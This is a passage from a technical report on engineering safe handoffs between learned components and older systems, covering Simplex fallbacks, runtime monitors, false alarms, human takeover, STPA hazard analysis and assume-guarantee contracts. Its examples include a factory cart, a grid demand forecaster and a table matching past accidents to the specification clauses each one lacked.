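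Tests on real equipment are still necessary. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm's monitors detected deliberately introduced faults, but the limits of the physical hardware interfered with some requirements that the arm had seemed to meet in simulation.

Simplex helps much less when no fallback action is reliably safe. People died at Dhahran because a Patriot battery did not fire, and in 2003 because one shot down a Tornado. A fallback also needs time to take over, and Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that their design works only if the process changes slowly enough to allow this.

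### Monitors with the same blind spots

A monitor is least useful if it fails whenever the model does. In the runway tests, the monitor that used the network's internal signals missed 94 percent of errors under the heaviest noise because the noise had disrupted those signals.

Duplicating a component doesn't protect against a fault that both copies share. In 2023, the backup for the UK's flight-plan system failed on the same input as the primary. *GURU* (2026) notes that the nuclear industry has long worried about software faults shared by identical copies, and that its established defence is to use different designs. A lidar check on a camera-based detector follows this principle, and the separately trained network that Zimmermann and colleagues use follows it to a lesser extent.

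A monitor completely separate from the learned system has less information, so it has to be more cautious. The lidar monitor in Perception Simplex can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake for something the car would have passed. Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use lane positions from the learned system. They prove that this keeps the original guarantee, because a fault in obstacle detection cannot affect the lane positions. The monitor may not use data from any stage that feeds the obstacle detector, since a fault there could make the detector miss an obstacle and also keep the monitor from catching the miss.

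The proof is useful but depends on a narrow definition of independence. Two functions count as independent if neither receives data from the other, directly or indirectly. Heavy rain could still make both fail at once. Bansal and colleagues calculate that using lane data makes an accident somewhat more likely when both fail together, a case their guarantee does not cover.

### False alarms and the off switch

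A monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate that checks ten images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false triggers, but it would also delay the fallback, and false alarms that come in clusters would still trigger the fallback.

People respond to false alarms by ignoring the monitor or switching it off. The designers of the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took this seriously. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. During development, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

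The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, with collision prevention last, was critical to pilots' acceptance. To find out what counted as interference, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The researchers concluded that the system would not be a nuisance if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. Pilots can also reduce the safety margin for low flying, or turn the system off.

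Another response is to make interventions gentler. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gradually mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the system kept a modified F-16 within its limits on acceleration, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is strong evidence that the approach works where instruments can measure the danger directly. The flights provide little evidence about whether a monitor can tell that a camera has missed a pedestrian, and the untrusted controller was a human.

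### The human operator as the fallback

Many systems rely on a person to take over when the automation fails. In the cart's formula, the person's reaction time becomes part of $\tau$. If someone needs five seconds to take over, a cart at 3 m/s travels 15 metres before it starts braking.

A human fallback may have only seconds to act, as in the Tempe crash. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off, so the operator was the last safeguard. Even an alert at the first radar detection would have left the operator only about 3.4 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, or slightly longer with harder braking than Uber's system allowed.

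Acting quickly may not be enough. Cruise's remote staff connected within seconds of the San Francisco collision but did not stop the car from pulling over. Two Lion Air crews faced the same MCAS fault a day apart, and only one landed safely. Individual cases like these can't provide an average takeover time, but they show that trained people facing the same fault can get very different results.

Sometimes the person can't respond at all. In May 2016, an F-16 student passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, told the student three times to recover, and cockpit warnings also went off. The automatic system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

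In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue that developers must plan for cases where the system is outside its design limits and handing control back to a person is "impracticable or unethical". People can still be a useful safeguard. Finland's grid operators can reject automated bids because they have minutes to think, and people can notice problems that no monitor was designed to detect.

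A more realistic design lets the automatic fallback act first and lets a person decide when to resume. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that stay under the trusted controller until an operator has assessed the problem. The operator has as long as the fallback can keep the system safe. A cart can stop and wait, and an aircraft can fly in circles while its fuel lasts.

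## How to write the specification for a handoff

A runtime monitor can check only conditions that someone has written down. The factory cart's monitor did not allow for a wet floor, because nobody had noted that it relied on dry brakes. Before connecting a learned component to an older system, engineers need a way to find such assumptions and a specification format for recording them.

### Finding the hidden assumptions

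System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding hazards, including those that arise when every component meets its requirements. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements did not include them. The software began reading the sensors early, to even out the load on the processor, and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

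An STPA analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then draws a diagram of what controls what. Next, the analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists these four ways in a form that also suits AI systems. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen.

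The hypothetical grid operator that bought a learned demand forecaster is a good test case. The loss is a blackout, and the hazard is demand that exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve. The receiver is the reserve planner, and the control action is an order for tomorrow's reserve.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The planner orders no extra reserve for a day unlike any in the forecaster's training data |
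| Provided, but causes a hazard | The planner cuts the reserve from 1,596 to 996 MW because the average error fell |
| Wrong time or order | The planner orders extra reserve too late for slow power stations to start |
| Wrong duration | The planner releases the extra reserve on the second day of a four-day cold spell |

Next, the analyst looks for reasons a competent planner might do these things. The planner might order no extra reserve because the forecaster cannot report that a day is unfamiliar, or because a missing forecast leaves yesterday's figures on the screen. The planner might make the cut because the reserve rule uses the average error, or because the supplier changed the model without telling anyone that its largest errors had grown. Each reason points to something the specification should contain.

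*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that STPA also covers correct actions that the system fails to carry out. For example, a planner may order enough reserve and then lose it when power stations freeze, which no agreement between the forecaster and the planner can prevent.

Leveson and Thomas write that, in comparisons, STPA has found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. STPA considers the worst case and does not estimate how often it will happen, so the operator still needs a calculation to show that 996 MW is too little. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), STPA's steps fit conventional components well but need to be reinterpreted for trained control policies. An analyst can read a hand-written rule to see when it acts,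 but usually has to test a neural network to find out.

### Contracts as pairs of assumptions and guarantees

Engineers can record what they find in an assume–guarantee contract. Let $\mathbb{B}$ be the set of all possible behaviours, where a behaviour is one complete history of inputs and outputs. A contract is a pair $C=(A,G)$ of subsets of $\mathbb{B}$. The set $A$ contains the behaviours in which the component's surroundings are as it assumes, and $G$ contains those in which it delivers what it guarantees. A component that can produce the behaviours $I$ satisfies the contract if

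$$I\cap A\subseteq G$$

A component's guarantee applies only while its assumptions hold. Suppose the factory's detector guarantees at least 6 detections in any 12 consecutive images, on the assumption that nobody carries a large box. If somebody does, the detector can miss them in every image and still satisfy its contract. To protect that person, the factory must either make the assumption true, perhaps by banning large boxes from the aisle, or check it during operation and stop the cart when it fails.

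#### When one component may replace another

The usual rules use the saturated form of a contract, which replaces $G$ with $G\cup(\mathbb{B}\setminus A)$ and leaves the meaning unchanged. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard condition for replacement. A component built to contract $C_2$ may replace one built to $C_1$ if

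$$A_2\supseteq A_1 \quad\text{and}\quad G_2\subseteq G_1$$

The new contract needs "weaker assumptions and stronger promises", as *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) puts it. The new component has to work wherever the old one did and deliver at least as much.

By this rule, whether the learned demand forecaster is an acceptable replacement depends on what the old contract guarantees. If it guarantees an average error below 400 MW, the new forecaster qualifies, because its average error is 249 MW. If it guarantees that demand will exceed the forecast by more than 1,596 MW on at most 0.07 percent of days, the new forecaster fails, because this happens on 0.14 percent of days. The reserve planner needs the second guarantee, which a supplier does not provide by promising a "more accurate" model.

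#### When two contracts are compatible

Two connected components can each supply something that the other assumes. The composition of their contracts, in saturated form, is

$$G=G_1\cap G_2,\qquad A=(A_1\cap A_2)\cup\bigl(\mathbb{B}\setminus(G_1\cap G_2)\bigr)$$

The last part of $A$ contains behaviours that break a guarantee. Components that satisfy their contracts never produce these behaviours, so the environment does not have to rule them out.

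Suppose the cart's brake controller is guaranteed to stop the cart if it receives at least 6 detections in 12 images. The detector supplies those detections as long as nobody carries a large box, so the combined system has to assume only the condition about boxes. If the detector's supplier states that condition, it also appears in the contract for the whole cart, where the factory's managers can see it.

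The contracts are compatible if the combined $A$ is not empty. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) explains this to mean that the two work together properly in at least one environment. The cart's contracts pass this weak test because the cart would be safe in a factory without large boxes.

Zech and David (2026), in *Model-Driven Data Contracts for Digital Twin Services*, use a stricter test that suits a handoff better. They call data sources compatible with a service only if everything the sources may deliver meets the service's assumptions:

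$$D_{\text{source}}\subseteq A$$

One example is a program that predicts a building's energy use. It assumes that its count of occupants is at most 5 minutes old and 90 percent complete over the last 15 minutes, and that its weather data is at most 15 minutes old. If these assumptions hold, it guarantees 95 percent accuracy. An occupant count specified as at most 3 minutes old and 95 percent complete meets the requirements, as does weather data specified as at most 10 minutes old. A weather feed that could be 20 minutes old does not, and comparing the specifications would reveal this before anyone connected the feed.

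Developers can also generate a runtime monitor from the same contract, but some clauses are much easier to monitor than others. Software can check the age of a reading immediately, but it can check the accuracy of a forecast only after the event, which is too late for a receiver that has already acted. Zech and David have defined the language for these contracts but have not yet built a working prototype.

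### Error bounds that depend on the state

A camera may judge short distances well and long ones badly, so one error limit for all distances is either unsafe or wasteful. A perception contract gives a separate set of possible outputs, $M(x)$, for each true state $x$. Let $h(x,e)$ be the model's output in environment $e$, let $g$ be the controller, and let $f$ give the next state. Let $R$ be a set of safe states that the system can stay within. Miao and colleagues require two properties, for every $x$ in $R$ and every listed environment $e$:

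$$\text{Conformance: } h(x,e)\in M(x)$$

$$\text{Correctness: } f(x,g(y))\in R \ \text{ for every } y\in M(x)$$

Conformance means the model's actual errors stay within the stated bounds, and correctness means the controller keeps the system safe for any error within those bounds.

At 3 m/s, the factory cart must brake once a pallet is within 4.69 metres. Suppose tests show that its camera overestimates the distance by at most 0.3 metres when the pallet is less than 5 metres away, and by at most 1 metre when it is farther away. A controller that brakes at a reading of 4.69 metres fails the correctness condition, because a pallet 4.5 metres away could produce a reading of 4.8. Braking at a reading of 4.99 metres fixes this. If the contract gave only a single bound of 1 metre, the cart would have to brake at 5.69 metres, which would slow it down for no benefit.

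Researchers have used such contracts to verify lane-keeping software and automated drone landings. They build $M$ from recorded pairs of true states and model outputs. They can prove correctness by analysing the controller, but can only test conformance against more data, because no formula describes everything a camera and a neural network will do in fog. The proof therefore depends on how well the recorded data represents the conditions in which the system will operate.

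### Guarantees for separate situations

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating envelope into situations, such as rain at night, and give the learned component a separate guarantee for each. If the component has succeeded $r$ times and failed $s$ times in a situation, its expected success rate $E$ and the remaining uncertainty $u$ are, with the paper's default settings,

$$E=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

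With no data, $E$ is one half and $u$ is 1. More data moves $E$ towards the observed rate and $u$ towards zero. Herd and colleagues applied this to an object detector and a large set of driving images. For people, they found:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
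| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.08 |

The overall figure has almost no uncertainty, yet it is badly wrong for fog at dawn or dusk. Only 22 people appeared in those conditions, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 44 percent, all well below 65 percent. A receiver that had the separate figures could slow the car in fog, and an engineer could forbid driving in fog until more data arrived.

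The software may be unsure which situation it is in. If it gives rain an 80 percent chance, it counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather. When the researchers deliberately assigned successes from clear days to foggy ones, the guarantee for fog became too optimistic, most of all where there was little genuine data.

The number of situations grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations, more than twice the number of people in the test. Failures can also cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes at night, which is the factory's problem on a smaller scale. Old results count as much as new ones, so the figures can lag behind when a model's performance drifts, and the guarantees don't cover conditions that nobody listed. Herd and colleagues have so far tested only single components.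 The most important step at a handoff is making sure that one component's guarantee supports the next one's assumption, and they leave that for later work.

### What contract checks caught in real software

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *ECM Contracts*, tested whether contracts would have predicted failures that others had documented. They used modules for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separately written programs exchange messages. Each contract covered data formats and units, expected behaviour, resources, permissions, recovery from faults, and versions. A program compared the contracts without running the robots, and a prediction counted only if it identified the right kind of fault.

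The checks predicted 10 of 32 failures in one collection and 10 of 16 in another. Simpler checks of message types, delivery settings and version numbers predicted no more than 19 percent of the failures in either collection.

The most useful clauses covered routine matters. Clauses on version changes caught 11 of 25 relevant failures, typically ones in which a module still relied on something that another had renamed or removed. Clauses on resources caught two of the four conflicts in the second collection in which more than one module claimed control of the same thing. In a simulation that reproduced one such conflict, a robot moved 37 to 77 centimetres in four seconds when it took speed commands from one program, but only 2 to 8 centimetres when a second program also sent commands. The two braking systems in the Tempe Volvo had a similar conflict.

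Clauses on behaviour caught three failures, but ROS 2 already detects that type of mismatch. Clauses on recovery caught none, because those faults appear only when the system is running. Neither collection included a documented failure involving permissions.

Contracts would have prevented only a small share of all the bugs in the first collection, because the researchers judged just 32 of the 221 suitable for the test. They also wrote the contracts knowing what had gone wrong. To check for bias, they had an automated agent reconstruct the relevant fields for every successful prediction without knowing about the failures. The three resulting corrections lowered the second result from 71 to 62 percent. The checker raised no false alarms on 16 artificially repaired combinations, but it wrongly rejected one of six real repairs.

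The version check compares names, so it can detect that a module relies on a renamed message. A check of this kind would probably have missed the problem with Knight Capital's flag, which kept its name while its meaning changed. The modules tested were mostly drivers and other conventional robot software, so the test provides little evidence about statistical guarantees for learned components. It does suggest that teams should start with the routine clauses. Writing a contract may not take long, since a member of the research team who had not designed the checker wrote a complete one in 24 minutes, though that was a single trial.

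### A demand forecast, before and after

A grid operator's specification might describe its forecaster's output as an "hourly demand forecast in megawatts". That gives the subject, the interval and the unit, but the reader has to infer almost everything else.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that an interface to a learned component also define each output's meaning, validity period, uncertainty and origin, and how the component reports something unknown. The contract below adds clauses suggested by the accidents in other industries, covering authority, receivers and model changes. The figures are invented for the hypothetical grid, which has a peak demand of 20,000 MW.

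| Clause | Text | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Average power that customers draw from the grid in the hour, after using their own solar power | Forecaster |
| Units | Megawatts, for hours that start on the hour in universal time | Forecaster |
| Range | 6,000 to 24,000 MW. The planner sends any other value to a person and never trims it to fit | Both |
| Age | Weather data at most 6 hours old and demand readings at most 1 hour old. Each forecast carries the time of its oldest input | Data suppliers, forecaster |
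| Uncertainty | A margin that demand exceeds on at most 1 day in 100, given separately for ordinary and unusual weather | Forecaster |
| Operating envelope | Combinations of temperature, season and type of day that occur at least 20 times in the training data. All other forecasts carry the mark "unfamiliar" | Forecaster |
| Unknown values | A "no forecast" code with a reason, never a zero, a blank or a repeat of the last value. The planner then holds the reserve for unusual days | Both |
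| Output rate | One forecast an hour. After two hours without one, the planner acts as if it had received "no forecast" | Both |
| Authority to act | The forecast may raise the reserve automatically. A named person must approve any cut of more than 5 percent | Planner |
| Receivers | Reserve planning, plant scheduling and the market desk. Any other team must register first | All receivers |
| Model changes | 60 days' notice. The old and new versions run side by side, and the planner recalculates the reserve before the switch | Forecaster's supplier |

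The operating envelope covers combinations of conditions because separate limits on each condition would miss important cases. For example, a forecaster's training data might include plenty of cold days and Christmas Eves but no cold Christmas Eve like the one in 2022.

The uncertainty clause needs separate margins for ordinary and unusual days, for a similar reason. On 1 day in 100, the learned forecaster's typical error is five times as large as usual. A single margin would have to be about 740 MW for demand to exceed the forecast plus the margin on only 1 day in 100 overall. Demand would still exceed that total on 31 percent of unusual days, even though the forecaster met its guarantee on average. Applying the 1-in-100 limit to each kind of day would give margins of about 700 MW for ordinary days and 3,490 MW for unusual ones.

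The planner cannot use these margins directly as reserves, because a shortfall on 1 day in 100 is far too often. The margins are inputs to the reserve calculation, which also has to change to accept two figures instead of one. If nobody can change the calculation, the operator can put a small program in front of it that selects the right margin each day. That program is then a receiver too and needs its own entry in the contract.

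### Which clause was missing in each accident

The table below applies the same clauses to the main cases. Its entries are judgements based on what investigators, courts and journalists have published, and are less certain for unresolved cases.

| Case | AI's role | Missing clause | What no clause would have fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Confirmed | Meaning of "other" and of a changed label; priority between two braking systems | The operator was not watching the road |
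| San Francisco, 2023 | Confirmed | An "undetermined" value for the place of impact | The Nissan threw the woman into the robotaxi's path |
| Zillow, 2021 | Confirmed | Error on homes whose owners accept an offer; authority to set offers | Managers allegedly raised the prices |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Precedent | Maximum running time, in hours | The corrected software arrived a day late |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Precedent | Range of the reading; limit on repeated action | A wrong but plausible reading, which only a second sensor could expose |
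| UK flight plans, 2023 | Precedent | Navigation codes can repeat; what to do with one bad plan | Little, if programmers had followed both clauses |
| Tornado, 2003 | Precedent | Operating envelope of the missile criteria; meaning of IFF silence | The aircraft's undetected IFF fault |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Precedent | Too little is public to judge | Too little is public to judge |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Precedent | A display that separates "no reply" from "IFF faulty" | Poor joint training and planning |
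| Blackout, 2003 | Precedent | A signal that the alarms have stopped; age of line data | Overgrown trees |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Precedent | Conditions in which volume reflects real buyers; a price limit | Buyers withdrew from a falling market |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Precedent | Notice that the flag's meaning had changed; maximum order rate | A technician missed one server |
| False headlines, 2013 and 2025 | Unresolved | Origin of the report and independent confirmation | Established outlets repeated the same rumour in 2025 |
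| Minab, 2026 | Unresolved | Age of the oldest fact; compulsory vetting | People can ignore a warning about old data |
| Bank outages, November 2026 | Unresolved | Maximum number of patches that staff can test | Attackers can exploit flaws that wait for a patch |
| Friendly fire, 2026 | Unresolved | Too little is public to judge | Too little is public to judge |
| US ground stop, November 2026 | Excluded | Maximum number of messages from one device | The fault in the fibre-optic line |

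Most of these clauses would fit in a sentence, and few require any knowledge of machine learning. Several limit time or quantity, such as hours of running, orders per second or patches per day. Others let the receiver detect when its source has stopped working or has no answer.

A clause is useless if nobody has to act on it, so a contract should name the person who must respond as well as the limit. At Dhahran, at Knight Capital and reportedly at Minab, the organization had the relevant information, but it had not reached anyone with a duty to respond.

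The table also benefits from hindsight, as did Qin and colleagues, who wrote contracts for failures they already knew about. It is easy to ask for a maximum running time after Dhahran. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons, analysts studied a system without being told of an accident, and only STPA found the cause. This suggests that a careful team could have found some of the missing clauses beforehand, but it would also have written many others that added expense and never mattered.

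### Concepts that resist definition

Nobody can write a complete specification of "pedestrian". The word covers a person pushing a bicycle, a child in a cardboard costume and a worker kneeling beside a manhole, and two annotators may disagree about any of them. If a contract's guarantee depends on the word, people may also disagree about whether the guarantee has been met.

The receiving system often does not need the definition of a label. To avoid an object, planning software needs the object's position, its possible speed and direction, and how long those estimates hold. The safer rule for Tempe is to plan for an unidentified object to move in any direction, which requires no definition of "pedestrian". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* similarly recommends that a "pedestrian" label come with its supporting evidence, its uncertainty, where and when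 it is valid, and the conditions in which it is reliable.

This works less well where the receiver's own rule uses the concept. For example, a car must give way to pedestrians at a crossing, and an armed force must not attack a school. A contract cannot remove doubt about whether the concept applies, but it can specify who decides doubtful cases and what happens in the meantime.

### Guarantees that rest on data

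In contract theory, a behaviour either meets a guarantee or does not, but a learned component meets its guarantee only some of the time. Critics can fairly say that a proof based on such guarantees looks stronger than it is.

Some of the arithmetic engineers use for mechanical parts with known failure rates also applies here. If each of five components breaks its contract on at most 1 percent of days, there will be a breach somewhere on at most 5 percent of days. This limit holds even if the failures are related, so it avoids the mistake in the cart's braking calculation. However, it is a cautious figure, and it grows with every component in the chain.

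Rare failures are the harder problem. To show with 95 percent confidence that shortfalls occur on at most 0.07 percent of days, the grid operator would need $n$ days without one, where

$$(1-0.0007)^n\le 0.05$$

That takes about 4,280 days, or nearly 12 years, even if days are independent and nobody changes the model. A margin that demand exceeds on at most 1 day in 100 is easier to support, because about 300 days without a failure are enough. But the most important clause in the contract, the one for unusual weather, has the least evidence to support it. Unusual weather comes on only 1 day in 100, so collecting 300 such days would take about 82 years.

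The operator can borrow records from other grids or simulate extreme weather, but both add assumptions. It would be more honest to state in the contract how few unusual days the margin is based on, as CUBICS does for fog, and let the planner add a safety allowance. The fallback has to handle whatever the margin and allowance don't cover.

### Old systems without documents

A contract needs two sides, but engineers can write one for a system that already exists, even if its designers have retired or left no records. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a team that did this for the space-debris arm after the grasping system was built. The team wrote 20 requirements, including ones for a valid grasping point and the force of contact, and checked them with mathematical proofs and runtime monitors. Qin and colleagues also reconstructed their contracts from published interfaces and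 did not need the original designers.

When the old system's interface is undocumented, engineers can test a copy of the system with late, missing, repeated and extreme inputs and record what it does. They might learn, for instance, whether a blank forecast stops the reserve calculation or counts as zero demand. These tests don't show how the system handles inputs that nobody thought to try.

Records of normal operation reveal less about an older system than tests with unusual inputs do. A specification inferred from the history of the UK's flight-plan software would have contained the same hidden assumption as the program, that navigation codes don't repeat, because millions of earlier plans had not exposed it. Someone who knew that codes can repeat could have tested a plan with a repeated code on a copy of the software in an afternoon.
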